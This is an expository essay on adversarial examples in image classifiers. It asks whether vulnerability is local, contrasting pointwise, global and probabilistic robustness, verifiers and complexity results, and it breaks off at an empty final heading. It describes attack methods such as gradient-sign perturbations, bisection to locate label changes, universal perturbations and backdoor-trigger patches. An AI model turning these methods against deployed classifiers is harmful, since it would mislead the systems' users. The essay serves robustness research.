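# Whether adversarial vulnerability is a local property of a network, and what follows for robustness testing

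## Adversarial examples and three meanings of "local"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network gives the altered copy a different label. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, partly because a small change to an image is easy to define numerically and anyone can check that the picture still shows the same object.

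*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". The researchers tested networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), ImageNet photographs and images from YouTube. For each image, they ran a numerical search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, and the search succeeded every time, in every network. On the digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still labelled correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the errors lie in low-probability "pockets" close to almost every image, which random sampling would seldom find.

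That picture suggests a separate, local fault near each image. Their other findings fit it less well. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that had a different architecture or were trained on different digits, and plain linear classifiers were vulnerable too. So from the start, the phenomenon could be explained either by a fault near each input or by something that many inputs share. Researchers have since used the word "local" for several ideas, some of which can be true while others are false.

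### Classifiers, distances and neighbourhoods

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so n = 784. A colour image from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, has 32 by 32 pixels with three values each, so n = 3,072. The network computes a score for every label and returns the highest-scoring label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes.

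Whether a change to an image is small depends on the norm, which is the way its size is measured. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change at any single pixel. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit is a change of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm but 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both.

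The neighbourhood of x is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x under the chosen norm, which is a ball under ℓ2 and a box under ℓ∞. Researchers choose ε so that nothing in the neighbourhood should have a different label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued from precision that because an image file with 8 bits per pixel discards anything below 1/255 of the range, a classifier should not respond to differences that small. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, relied on human judgement instead and used ε = 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

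An adversarial example for x is then a point in the neighbourhood that the classifier labels wrongly, although it labels x correctly. Papers differ over whether "wrongly" means different from the true label or different from the label the classifier gave x. The two conventions agree whenever the classifier labels x correctly.

### The verdict, the distance and the share

Three quantities describe how a classifier behaves around one input, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

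The crudest meaning is a yes-or-no verdict. A classifier is locally robust at x if it gives every point in the neighbourhood of x the same label as x. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of methods for proving properties of networks, defines robustness this way, as does most of the verification literature.

The adversarial distance, r(x), is the length of the smallest change to x that alters the predicted label. Szegedy and colleagues were searching for this distance. Later, Bastani and colleagues called it pointwise robustness, Kwiatkowska and Zhang called it the maximal safe radius, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, called it the robustness of the classifier at x. Geometrically, it is the distance from x to the decision boundary. The classifier is locally robust at x when r(x) is greater than ε, so knowing r(x) is enough to determine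 local robustness at x for every ε.

The failure share, p(x), is the probability that a point drawn at random from the neighbourhood is misclassified. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the same quantity "probabilistic vulnerability", and its complement, 1 − p(x), is called probabilistic robustness. Unlike the verdict and the distance, p(x) requires a choice of distribution, because points can be drawn uniformly from the neighbourhood or with some other weighting.

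Two inputs can have the same r(x) but very different p(x), as an example in two dimensions shows. Inputs A and B each sit at the centre of a disc of radius 1. Around A, the decision boundary is a straight line half a unit from the centre, and the wrong label occupies the segment beyond it, about 20% of the disc's area. Around B, the wrong label occupies only a strip 0.02 wide that runs inward from the rim and stops half a unit from the centre, covering about 0.3% of the disc. The classifier fails the local robustness test at both inputs, and r(x) is 0.5 at both, but a random point in the disc is misclassified roughly sixty times as often around A as around B.

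Webb and colleagues argue from this gap that once a single counterexample exists, the verdict does not show how robust the network is, and that the minimum distance shows little about how common adversarial examples are. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to this line of work, adds that a reliability engineer usually needs the risk of failure to be below some threshold, and seldom needs it to be zero. The argument is sound for noise, dirt on a lens and other disturbances not chosen by an attacker. It is much weaker against someone who searches for the worst point, because they can find the thin strip near B and its thinness does not matter to them. Zhao accepts this division and leaves worst-case questions to security.

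### Robust accuracy as an average of verdicts

All of this concerns one input at a time. To compare whole models, researchers average over a test set. The most common figure is robust accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is locally robust:

robust accuracy = (number of test inputs with a correct label and a robust verdict) / (number of test inputs).

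Each input contributes a 1 or a 0 to the accuracy figure. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes the procedure as defining a set of permitted changes for each input separately, then measuring accuracy on the worst member of each set. In practice, evaluators often run an attack and count an input as robust if the attack fails. A failed attack doesn't prove that the input is robust, so the reported figure can be too high but never too low.

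Other averages keep more local detail. Bastani and colleagues define adversarial frequency as the probability that r(x) is at most ε for an input drawn from the data distribution, and adversarial severity as the average of r(x) among the inputs that fail. Two networks may fail on the same proportion of inputs, one only under changes close to ε and the other under much smaller ones, and only severity distinguishes them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues average r(x) after dividing it by the size of the image. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) goes further by treating the minimal change as a field over all the data and examining how much of the data becomes vulnerable as the threshold rises.

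The choice of average can change how robust a model appears. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, includes a standard 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 that labels 94.85% of clean test images correctly. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%. Under uniform random noise with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, however, the images it had labelled correctly kept the right label 97.64% of the time on average. This rate varied between images. Noise changed the label no more than 1% of the time for about 90% of them, but more than 10% of the time for about 5%.

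Zhang and colleagues also tested a copy of the network after adversarial training, a method that generates adversarial examples during training and fits the network to them. Its robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 46.34%. Its average p(x) also fell, but only from 2.36% to 0.37%. The two networks differ greatly in robust accuracy, but both look fairly safe when judged by average p(x). Even that comparison depends on the type of noise. At a larger radius of 0.12, the standard network kept the right label 47% of the time under uniform noise and 31% of the time under Gaussian noise.

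### Three claims under one word

To say that adversarial vulnerability is local may be to make a claim about definitions, about causes or about evidence.

The definitional claim is that robustness is defined at a point, by how the classifier behaves in a neighbourhood of radius ε around a fixed input x. The explanatory claim is that x is vulnerable because of how the function behaves near x, not because of structure that x shares with other inputs. The evidential claim is that an evaluator learns how robust the model is by examining the neighbourhoods of sampled inputs.

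The definitional claim has the most explicit supporters. In *CAMUS* (2019), which presents a framework for verifying networks that learn from simulated images, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues title a section "Adversarial robustness: a local property" and explain that the property is tied to a particular sample. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that every testing approach it covers relates to local robustness, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds that much of the evaluation literature also focuses on local robustness. Zhao classifies even the probabilistic version as local, because p(x) describes the region around a single input.

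Robustness is defined at a given input partly for convenience. Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023) write in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* that ideally one would prove robustness for every valid input, but that in practice people have studied it at a given one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call the global property intractable to verify. The local definition therefore reflects what verifiers can compute, not a discovery about networks.

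A useful sense of robustness that does not reduce to facts about single inputs would count against the definitional claim. Global robustness is a weak candidate because it only repeats the local condition at every input, and no classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy it throughout a connected input space. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a probabilistic property defined over the whole model rather than at a chosen input. Zhao describes a related property, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which requires that when two randomly drawn inputs are close together, their outputs differ, with high probability, by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Neither property refers to a particular test point, but both still compare inputs with their near neighbours. A universal perturbation, which is one fixed small change that alters the label of most inputs,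 is a better counterexample because separate verdicts on each input do not show whether the same change altered the label each time.

### A classifier with one direction of weakness

The definitional claim does not imply the explanatory one, and a linear classifier is enough to prove it. Such a classifier computes a single score,

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching pixel value, and b is a constant. It outputs one label when the score is positive and another when the score is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface on which the score is zero.

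A change δ moves the score by w·δ, whatever x happens to be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ is at most ||w|| times ||δ||, where the double bars stand for ℓ2 length, and it reaches that limit only when δ points along w or directly against it. To reach the boundary, δ has to move the score by |w·x + b|. The shortest change that does so has length

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ||w||,

and it is δ = −(w·x + b) w / ||w||². Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give both formulas, and apply them repeatedly to linear approximations of a deep network in order to attack it. Under the ℓ∞ norm the sum of the absolute weights replaces ||w|| in the denominator, and the worst change shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives the two cases from one principle, the duality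 of norms.

If w = (3, 4) and b = 0, then ||w|| = 5. The input (1, 1) has a score of 7 and an adversarial distance of 1.4, while (2, −1) has a score of 2 and a distance of 0.4. With ε = 0.5, the classifier is locally robust at (1, 1) but not at (2, −1), so local robustness depends on the input. The shortest harmful changes, (−0.84, −1.12) at (1, 1) and (−0.24, −0.32) at (2, −1), are nevertheless both multiples of (3, 4). The same is true for every other input, with the sign reversed on the other side of the boundary. The changes all lie along the same line because w sets their direction, and an input's position determines only how far along that line the change must go.

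Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind, a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits. They then shifted every pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight, without studying the digits individually, and the error rate rose to 99%.

The example also shows that, in high dimensions, a classifier can be non-robust at a point even when its failure share there is tiny. Suppose that all 784 weights have the same size and that x sits at half the permitted ℓ∞ distance from the boundary, so the classifier is not robust at x. Uniform random noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and these changes largely cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts p(x) below 10⁻⁴². An evaluator who sampled the neighbourhood at random would almost certainly never see an error,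 even though the classifier is extremely simple and has no pockets.

### What would settle the other two claims

Szegedy and colleagues come closest to stating the explanatory claim with their pocket picture. They speculated that adversarial inputs might be rare yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, and so lie near virtually every test case. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this picture. They argued that the direction of the change matters most, "rather than the specific point in space", so a harmful change carries over from one clean input to another. As evidence, they moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and tracked the scores. The wrong labels filled long, unbroken stretches rather than isolated points.

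Adversarial examples can transfer between networks, but this does not show that different inputs share a weakness. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Minimal adversarial examples made for one network caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of similar strength caused about 2.5%. When the researchers amplified the changes by about 40%, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new strength still caused less than 3%. These results rule out the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of a single training run. But each digit was tested only with the change made for it, so the results do not show whether the same change would work on another digit.

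Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier, so they have similar weights and are vulnerable in similar directions. They tested this by comparing the wrong labels that different models chose. When a deep network and a simple linear-type model both misclassified an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds only close to particular points, the agreement was 54.3%. The researchers concede that the hypothesis does not explain every error. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w and changes from input to input, so the linear argument applies only to the extent that gradients at different inputs point in similar directions.

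A direct test would take the change that fools the network at x and add it to distant inputs. If it fools the network there too, that is evidence against the explanatory claim. If it works at x and almost nowhere else, and if repairing the function near x leaves other inputs as vulnerable as before, the claim looks right.

Bastani and colleagues make the evidential claim explicit by defining adversarial frequency as a probability over the whole data distribution and estimating it from a sample, in practice the test set. Ranking models by robust accuracy relies on the same inference. The inference can fail because the local measurements are wrong. When Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial examples found by one search method, it appeared more robust by that method but not by a more accurate one. The inference can also fail because the sample does not resemble the inputs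 the model receives in use. The clearest evidence against the claim would be two models with matching results on every sampled neighbourhood but very different failure rates in use.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a different objection. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new input is surrounded by adversarial examples, so a proportion measured on other inputs offers little practical confidence. This is a fair objection about individual predictions, but it doesn't invalidate the estimate of the proportion. If robust accuracy is 46%, we can expect a little under half of similar new inputs to withstand attack, although we can't tell which ones.

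How much an evaluator can infer from one neighbourhood about the others depends on whether the explanatory claim is true. In the linear classifier, one minimal change is enough to find the direction of w, and so the weak direction at every untested input. If vulnerability came in unrelated pockets, the evaluator would learn only about the neighbourhoods tested, and could draw conclusions about the rest only from the statistics of the sample.

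## Robustness at one input and robustness everywhere

Calling a network robust or vulnerable can mean different things, depending on which inputs and which changes to them are considered. The table lists four statements that are easy to confuse, with δ standing for any change no larger than ε.

| Name | In words | In symbols | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust at x | No change works at this x | for every δ, label(x + δ) = label(x) | One change that alters the label of x |
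| Robust everywhere | No change works at any x | for every x and every δ, label(x + δ) = label(x) | One change that alters the label of any one input |
| Universal perturbation | One change works at most x | there is a δ such that, for most x, label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) | Proof that every change fails on at least half of the inputs |
| Nowhere robust | Every x has some change that works | for every x there is a δ such that label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) | One input at which no change works |

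Local robustness means that a network is robust at a given input x, while global robustness means that it is robust at every input, including images of pure noise and images halfway between two digits. A network can easily be robust at some inputs and not at others. A single adversarial example proves that it isn't robust everywhere, and a single certificate proves that it is robust for at least one input.

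A classifier can be nowhere robust and still have no universal perturbation, because a universal perturbation must be the same change for most inputs, and each input may need a different one. Suppose that a classifier takes a single number as input, that its two labels alternate in stripes two units wide, and that ε is 1. Every input is within one unit of a different stripe, so the classifier is nowhere robust. But a shift of one unit to the right changes the label only in the right half of each stripe, and inputs in the left half need a shift to the left. No single shift of at most one unit changes the label of more than half of the inputs, so there is no universal perturbation. Conversely, if one perturbation fools a classifier on 90% of inputs, the classifier may still be robust at the other 10%.

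### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that, for any ε, a classifier on real-valued inputs cannot be robust everywhere if it uses more than one label.

The proof needs only two inputs, a and b, with different labels. If each pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, the straight line from a to b consists entirely of valid inputs. (If the domain is connected but doesn't contain the whole line, a chain of short steps replaces it.) We can mark points along the line, starting at a and ending at b, with gaps no larger than ε. Each marked point then lies in the neighbourhood of the one before it. If the classifier were robust at every marked point, each would have the same label as the next, and b would have the same label as a. Since a and b have different labels, the classifier is not robust at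 one or more of the marked points.

We can also find a single point that fails for every ε. As we move from a towards b, the unbroken run of a's label ends at some point z. Inputs with a's label and inputs with a different label both lie arbitrarily close to z, so every neighbourhood of z contains more than one label.

Because the proof is constructive, it also gives a quick way to find a failure in a network of any size. The method starts with two images that have different labels, checks the label of the image halfway between them, and keeps a half whose ends still have different labels. Two images are at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so repeating this step ten times produces a pair less than 0.001 apart with different labels.

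Izza and Marques-Silva looked for such pairs with Marabou, a general-purpose verifier. The 2025 conference version of their paper reports results for five image networks. In three of them, Marabou found a pair within a minute at every ε tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. In the other two, both convolutional, it reached the one-hour limit without an answer. Since a pair must exist in all five, the time-outs reflect the difficulty of the search and are not evidence of robustness.

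If pixels can take only 256 values, the result holds only when ε is at least one step, the smallest possible change. The result can also fail if ties count in the classifier's favour. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, constructs a function with a strip between its two classes where both labels share the top score, so that either is acceptable. Wurm calls such functions very artificial and notes that the usual training methods do not produce them.

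### Whether verdicts at sampled points are wrong

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much stronger conclusion from the theorem, and illustrate it with a model small enough to check by hand. They trained a linear classifier with one feature on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The trained model outputs label 1 when

0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

which puts the boundary at x = 0.69459. The nearest training point, 0.7, is 0.0054 away. The classifier is therefore robust at all five training points for any ε below 0.0054, and at 0.69459 it is not robust for any ε at all.

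Izza and Marques-Silva say that anyone who tested only the training points and declared the model robust would be wrong. They apply the same reasoning to VNN-COMP, an annual contest between neural-network verifiers. They report that its organisers choose test inputs by sampling existing datasets at random, and say that any contest result indicating that a network is robust is "necessarily incorrect".

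The failure at 0.69459 does not overturn the verdict at 0.7. With ε = 0.005, that verdict covers the interval from 0.695 to 0.705, where every number has label 1, and 0.69459 lies outside it. Overturning a verdict at x requires a differently labelled point in the neighbourhood of x, but the theorem guarantees only that the label changes somewhere between the two classes. Both statements about the one-feature model are true because they concern different inputs.

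The objection succeeds against anyone who infers "robust everywhere" from verdicts at sampled points, because that conclusion is false for every classifier with two labels. But the theorem does not show how common the failures are. If inputs to the one-feature model were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε were 0.005, the classifier would be non-robust at only 1% of them.

In the 2025 version, Izza and Marques-Silva softened their description of the usual experimental set-up from "misguided" to "inconclusive", but they still call the contest's verdicts of robustness necessarily incorrect. "Inconclusive" is fair if the question is how the network behaves at untested inputs.

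They anticipate the reply that testers care only about inputs that resemble the data. They point out that verifiers based on automated reasoning treat every point in a neighbourhood as possible, however unlikely. If testers use the input distribution to choose which neighbourhoods to examine, they should also use it inside each neighbourhood, and nobody has a clear way to do that. Testers also have to infer the distribution from a negligible fraction of all possible inputs. Even if they infer it correctly, an unlikely input can still occur, and the distribution may drift after deployment.

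The complaint that it is inconsistent to sample images but consider every change to them is weak. Doing both makes sense if the world supplies the image and an attacker supplies the change. The points about unknown and drifting distributions are much stronger, but they limit only what a tester can infer statistically about other inputs. They do not make a proven verdict false at the input the verifier checked.

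Izza and Marques-Silva also conclude that robustness "cannot be certified". They start from Cohen and colleagues' (2019) definition, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee that the prediction is constant in some set around it. Izza and Marques-Silva formalise this with the same ε at every input, which turns it into "robust everywhere". But under the original definition, the set can be smaller near the boundary. In the one-feature model, the certified radius could be almost 0.305 at x = 1 and almost 0.0054 at x = 0.7, and only the boundary point itself would have no certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be certifiable, also treats certification input by input, as returning a radius within which the classification of a given sample is robust.

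### Global definitions that a classifier can satisfy

A global definition is useful only if it allows the label to change at the decision boundary. Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex in 2017, compare scores instead of labels. They require that whenever two inputs are within ε of each other, the network's scores differ by no more than a fixed amount c. If the permitted difference is instead proportional to the distance between the inputs, this becomes a global Lipschitz bound. In the one-feature model, inputs 0.01 apart have scores at most 0.0093 apart, so the model satisfies the condition for ε = 0.01 and c = 0.01 even though its label changes at 0.69459.

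For that reason, Izza and Marques-Silva dismiss bounded output change as uninteresting for classifiers, but it can still guarantee that some inputs keep their labels. If no score can change by more than c, the gap between two scores can change by at most 2c, so any input whose top score leads by more than 2c keeps its label. When the output is a physical quantity, bounded change may be what the designer wants. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to very different control actions.

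Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define a classifier's confidence as the top score's lead over the next highest. Their definition of global robustness requires only that no permitted change alters the label of an input whose confidence is at least a threshold t. Their verifier looks for the smallest t that meets this requirement. With the size of the score as the confidence, that t is about 0.0093 for the one-feature model with ε = 0.01. The score at 0.7 is only 0.0050, so the guarantee does not cover that training point.

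Another repair gives the classifier an extra label, "abstain". Leino and colleagues (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a model globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other have different labels, unless the model abstains on at least one of them. If the one-feature model abstains on every input within 0.005 of its boundary, it satisfies this definition for ε = 0.01, and all five training points keep their labels. An attacker can still make the model abstain by moving 0.7 to 0.69, but cannot make it output label 0. A model that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee means little without a measure of accuracy. Leino and colleagues aim to train networks that abstain only on inputs unlike the data.

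In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use the network's confidence to define a similar condition. Under an earlier definition, no small change to an input could turn a high-confidence prediction into a different one, even one with low confidence. They found that networks that seemed secure could fail this test. Their weaker version requires two nearby inputs to have the same label only when the network is confident about both. It suits a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person, but is of little help if the system acts on every prediction.

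Other researchers restrict the inputs. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow (2019) uses a generative model, a model trained to produce realistic examples, to define a large, representative set of inputs on which to assert robustness. The guarantee then doesn't have to cover noise, but it depends on how well the generative model represents the inputs that will occur. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say they consider every possible image because the meaningful ones generally have no formal description.

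Some measures called global are built from local ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a tool, gRoMA, that draws random inputs from one output category, calculates a probabilistic local robustness score for each and averages the scores. The average comes with a bound on its statistical error, but it still summarizes local measurements, as robust accuracy does.

### What global verifiers can handle

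A local verifier tracks one unknown input through the network, while a global verifier has to track two, usually by running two copies of the network side by side and bounding the difference between them.

An example network from Athavale and colleagues shows why it helps to track the difference between two copies of a network directly. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1. Its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its output is their sum. Applying a standard bounding method to one copy gives an output between 0 and 3. Bounding two copies separately therefore shows only that their outputs differ by at most 3, even if their inputs are almost identical.

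Suppose that each input differs by at most 0.01 between the copies. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each differ by at most 0.02. Replacing negative values with zero cannot increase a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.04. Even this bound is loose, since the true maximum is 0.02. In a deep network, the excess can build up from layer to layer until the verifier fails to prove a property that holds. Fukuda and colleagues tighten the bounds by splitting the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen unit is positive or negative, and bounding each case separately.

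Global verification was already possible for small networks in 2022, when Wang, Wang and colleagues put the limit at several thousand neurons in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, addresses the harder question of when labels stay the same. They tested it on six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons, allowing three hours per problem. VHAGaR returns a lower and an upper bound on the threshold t, expressed as percentages of the highest confidence that any input can reach. The two bounds were 1.9 percentage points apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

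A tight bound can still give a weak guarantee. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with 100 neurons, VHAGaR placed t between 80% and 81% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The most confident images in the dataset reached only 73%. These figures are averages over classes, but they suggest that the guarantee covered few real digits, if any. At a radius of 0.05, t fell to between 57% and 58%, low enough to cover the most confident digits.

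Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the threshold for the larger radius from 70,000 dataset images and got 42%. Such an estimate can only be too low, since a dataset cannot contain every input, a limitation that *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) also stresses. VHAGaR searches every arrangement of pixels, and its worst cases may look nothing like digits, so the difference between 42% and 80% does not measure how many realistic failures sampling missed.

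Athavale and colleagues report that the previous solver for confidence-based robustness could handle only 15 ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero). Their tool, TwoSafe, handled networks with up to 500 such units, including networks with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Their benchmarks include a network used for real-time particle classification at CERN.

Fukuda and colleagues tested the largest networks, with 305 to 9,518 neurons, for bounded output change. They ran an existing verifier first, then ran their own, SABRE, on the problems it could not prove. Together, the two solved 319 of 817 problems, including 50 of the 156 for the largest network. In the aircraft-control problems, the inputs range over the whole operating region. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, they range only over a box around one seed image, which extends between 2/256 and 12/256 in each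 pixel. A proof for one of these image problems covers only pairs of nearby inputs in that box, so although the property is called "global", the proof is closer to a local guarantee than to one for all images.

### How hard each question is

Complexity theory offers another way to compare the four statements. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and to co-NP if every "no" does. For ReLU networks under the ℓ∞ norm, "Is this network robust at x?" is a co-NP question. In Wurm's 2024 argument, the short proof of a "no" lists which units are active and which condition fails, because the exact coordinates of an adversarial example might take too many digits to write down. Once those are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check that a suitable input exists.

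Wurm also proves that the question is co-NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other question in co-NP. Deciding whether the output change is bounded over all inputs is co-NP-complete too. The class is the same for one input and for every input because both properties can be stated using only "for every". In practice, global verifiers handle much smaller networks than local ones do, but this classification is too coarse to show that difference.

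"Nowhere robust" combines "for every x" with "there is a δ". *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) places it in Π₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks questions by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is", and robustness at one input is at the first level.

This result shows only that the question belongs to Π₂ᵖ, which puts an upper limit on its difficulty. Wurm leaves open whether it is also Π₂ᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other question in the class. Wurm nevertheless writes that certifying non-robustness everywhere is "therefore harder" than certifying robustness at one input. Membership alone cannot support that comparison, because every co-NP question also belongs to Π₂ᵖ.

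A backdoor trigger, a relative of the universal perturbation, is a fixed patch of pixels that forces the network to output a chosen label whatever the rest of the image contains. Wurm proves that if the pixel values come from a finite list, deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for questions that begin with "there is". A universal perturbation has to work only on most inputs, so deciding whether one exists is a question about proportions, and Wurm lists counting versions of these problems as open.

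All these classifications concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, co-NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time method works for every network, but it does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially. Particular networks may be much easier to check. For example, a certificate of robustness at one input disproves "nowhere robust", however hard that property is to decide in general.

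## Slope and curvature near an input

The best case for the explanatory claim is that even a network that is hard to verify may behave simply close to any one input. If the network acts almost like a linear classifier around x, then the top score's lead at x and the slope of that lead nearly determine the distance to the nearest wrong label. We could then explain why x is vulnerable without looking at any other input.

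### One linear map per region

The activation pattern at x is the list of ReLU units that are active, meaning that they receive a positive value and pass it on unchanged. While the pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to an affine function, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. For a network with three layers and no constants, the matrix, in the notation of Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, is

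F = W₃ Σ₂ W₂ Σ₁ W₁.

Each W holds the weights of one layer, and each Σ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks the active units. The W matrices are the same for every input, and the Σ matrices change only when the input crosses into a region with a different pattern of active units. If a single unit switches off at the crossing, F changes by a matrix of rank one. The network then responds differently to changes along one input direction, and as before to changes perpendicular to it.

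The two-input network from the global verification example has two such regions. Its output is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Where x₁ is larger than x₂, both units are active and the output is 2x₁. Where x₂ is larger, only the first unit is active and the output is x₁ + x₂. Suppose the network classifies an input as label 1 when the output is above 1 and as label 0 otherwise.

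### Margin divided by gradient

Let m(x) be the margin, the top score minus a rival label's score. In the example, it is the output minus 1. The gradient ∇m(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each input value. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ.

The label changes when the margin reaches zero. The gradient now plays the part that w played in the linear classifier, so the shortest change points directly against it, and

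r(x) ≈ m(x) / ||∇m(x)||.

With more than two labels, we repeat the calculation for each rival and keep the smallest result.

At (0.8, 0.1), the example network has a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of (2, 0), which gives an estimated distance of 0.3 to the nearest input with zero margin. That input is (0.5, 0.1), which is exactly 0.3 away. The estimate is always exact when the ball around x with the estimated distance as its radius fits inside one region.

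At (0.7, 0.65), the margin is 0.4 and the gradient is again (2, 0), so the estimate is 0.2. But a step of 0.2 leads to (0.5, 0.65), which lies in the other region. The output there is 1.15, and the label hasn't changed. The true distance is 0.25, to the corner of the boundary at (0.5, 0.5). The estimate is too small because the margin falls more slowly in the other region than the gradient at x implies. Where the margin falls faster than the gradient implies, the estimate is too large, which is the more dangerous error for a tester.

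### When curvature spoils the estimate

In a deep network, even a tiny change may switch many units, so the useful question is how much the gradient changes along the way. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use a simple inequality: the error of the linear prediction is at most the length of the change times the largest difference between the gradient at x and the gradient at any point within that length. It follows that if the gradient near x never differs from ∇m(x) by more than a fraction κ of its length, then

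estimate / (1 + κ) ≤ r(x) ≤ estimate / (1 − κ),

provided that the condition holds out to the larger of the two distances. If κ is one third, the true distance is between 0.75 and 1.5 times the estimate. A ReLU network's gradient jumps at every crossing, but the estimate survives as long as the jumps are small compared with the gradient itself.

For smooth classifiers, *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) bounds the same gap in terms of curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The paper is about telling people what to change to get a different automated decision, which is geometrically the same problem. The bound holds only if the gradient's length stays above a fixed positive value all the way to the boundary, which the paper calls a strong condition. The bound limits the size of the error but does not show whether the boundary is nearer or farther than the estimate.

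In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined how flat real boundaries are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and continued in this way up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at a similar distance. For a network with standard training, the image changes needed to reach the boundary were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. The search is approximate, so the true distances could be shorter.

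Those results are hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' pockets, at least if the pockets are small and isolated. Near these images, an attacker can target a broad stretch of the boundary. Random noise can still miss it, because 50 directions are few out of 3,072.

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature at boundary points around 50 images. The boundary curved more in directions where it was close to the image than in random directions, and at every point it curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. A linear approximation therefore describes adversarially trained networks better than standard ones, and it is least accurate in the directions an attacker would choose.

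### Local and global Lipschitz constants

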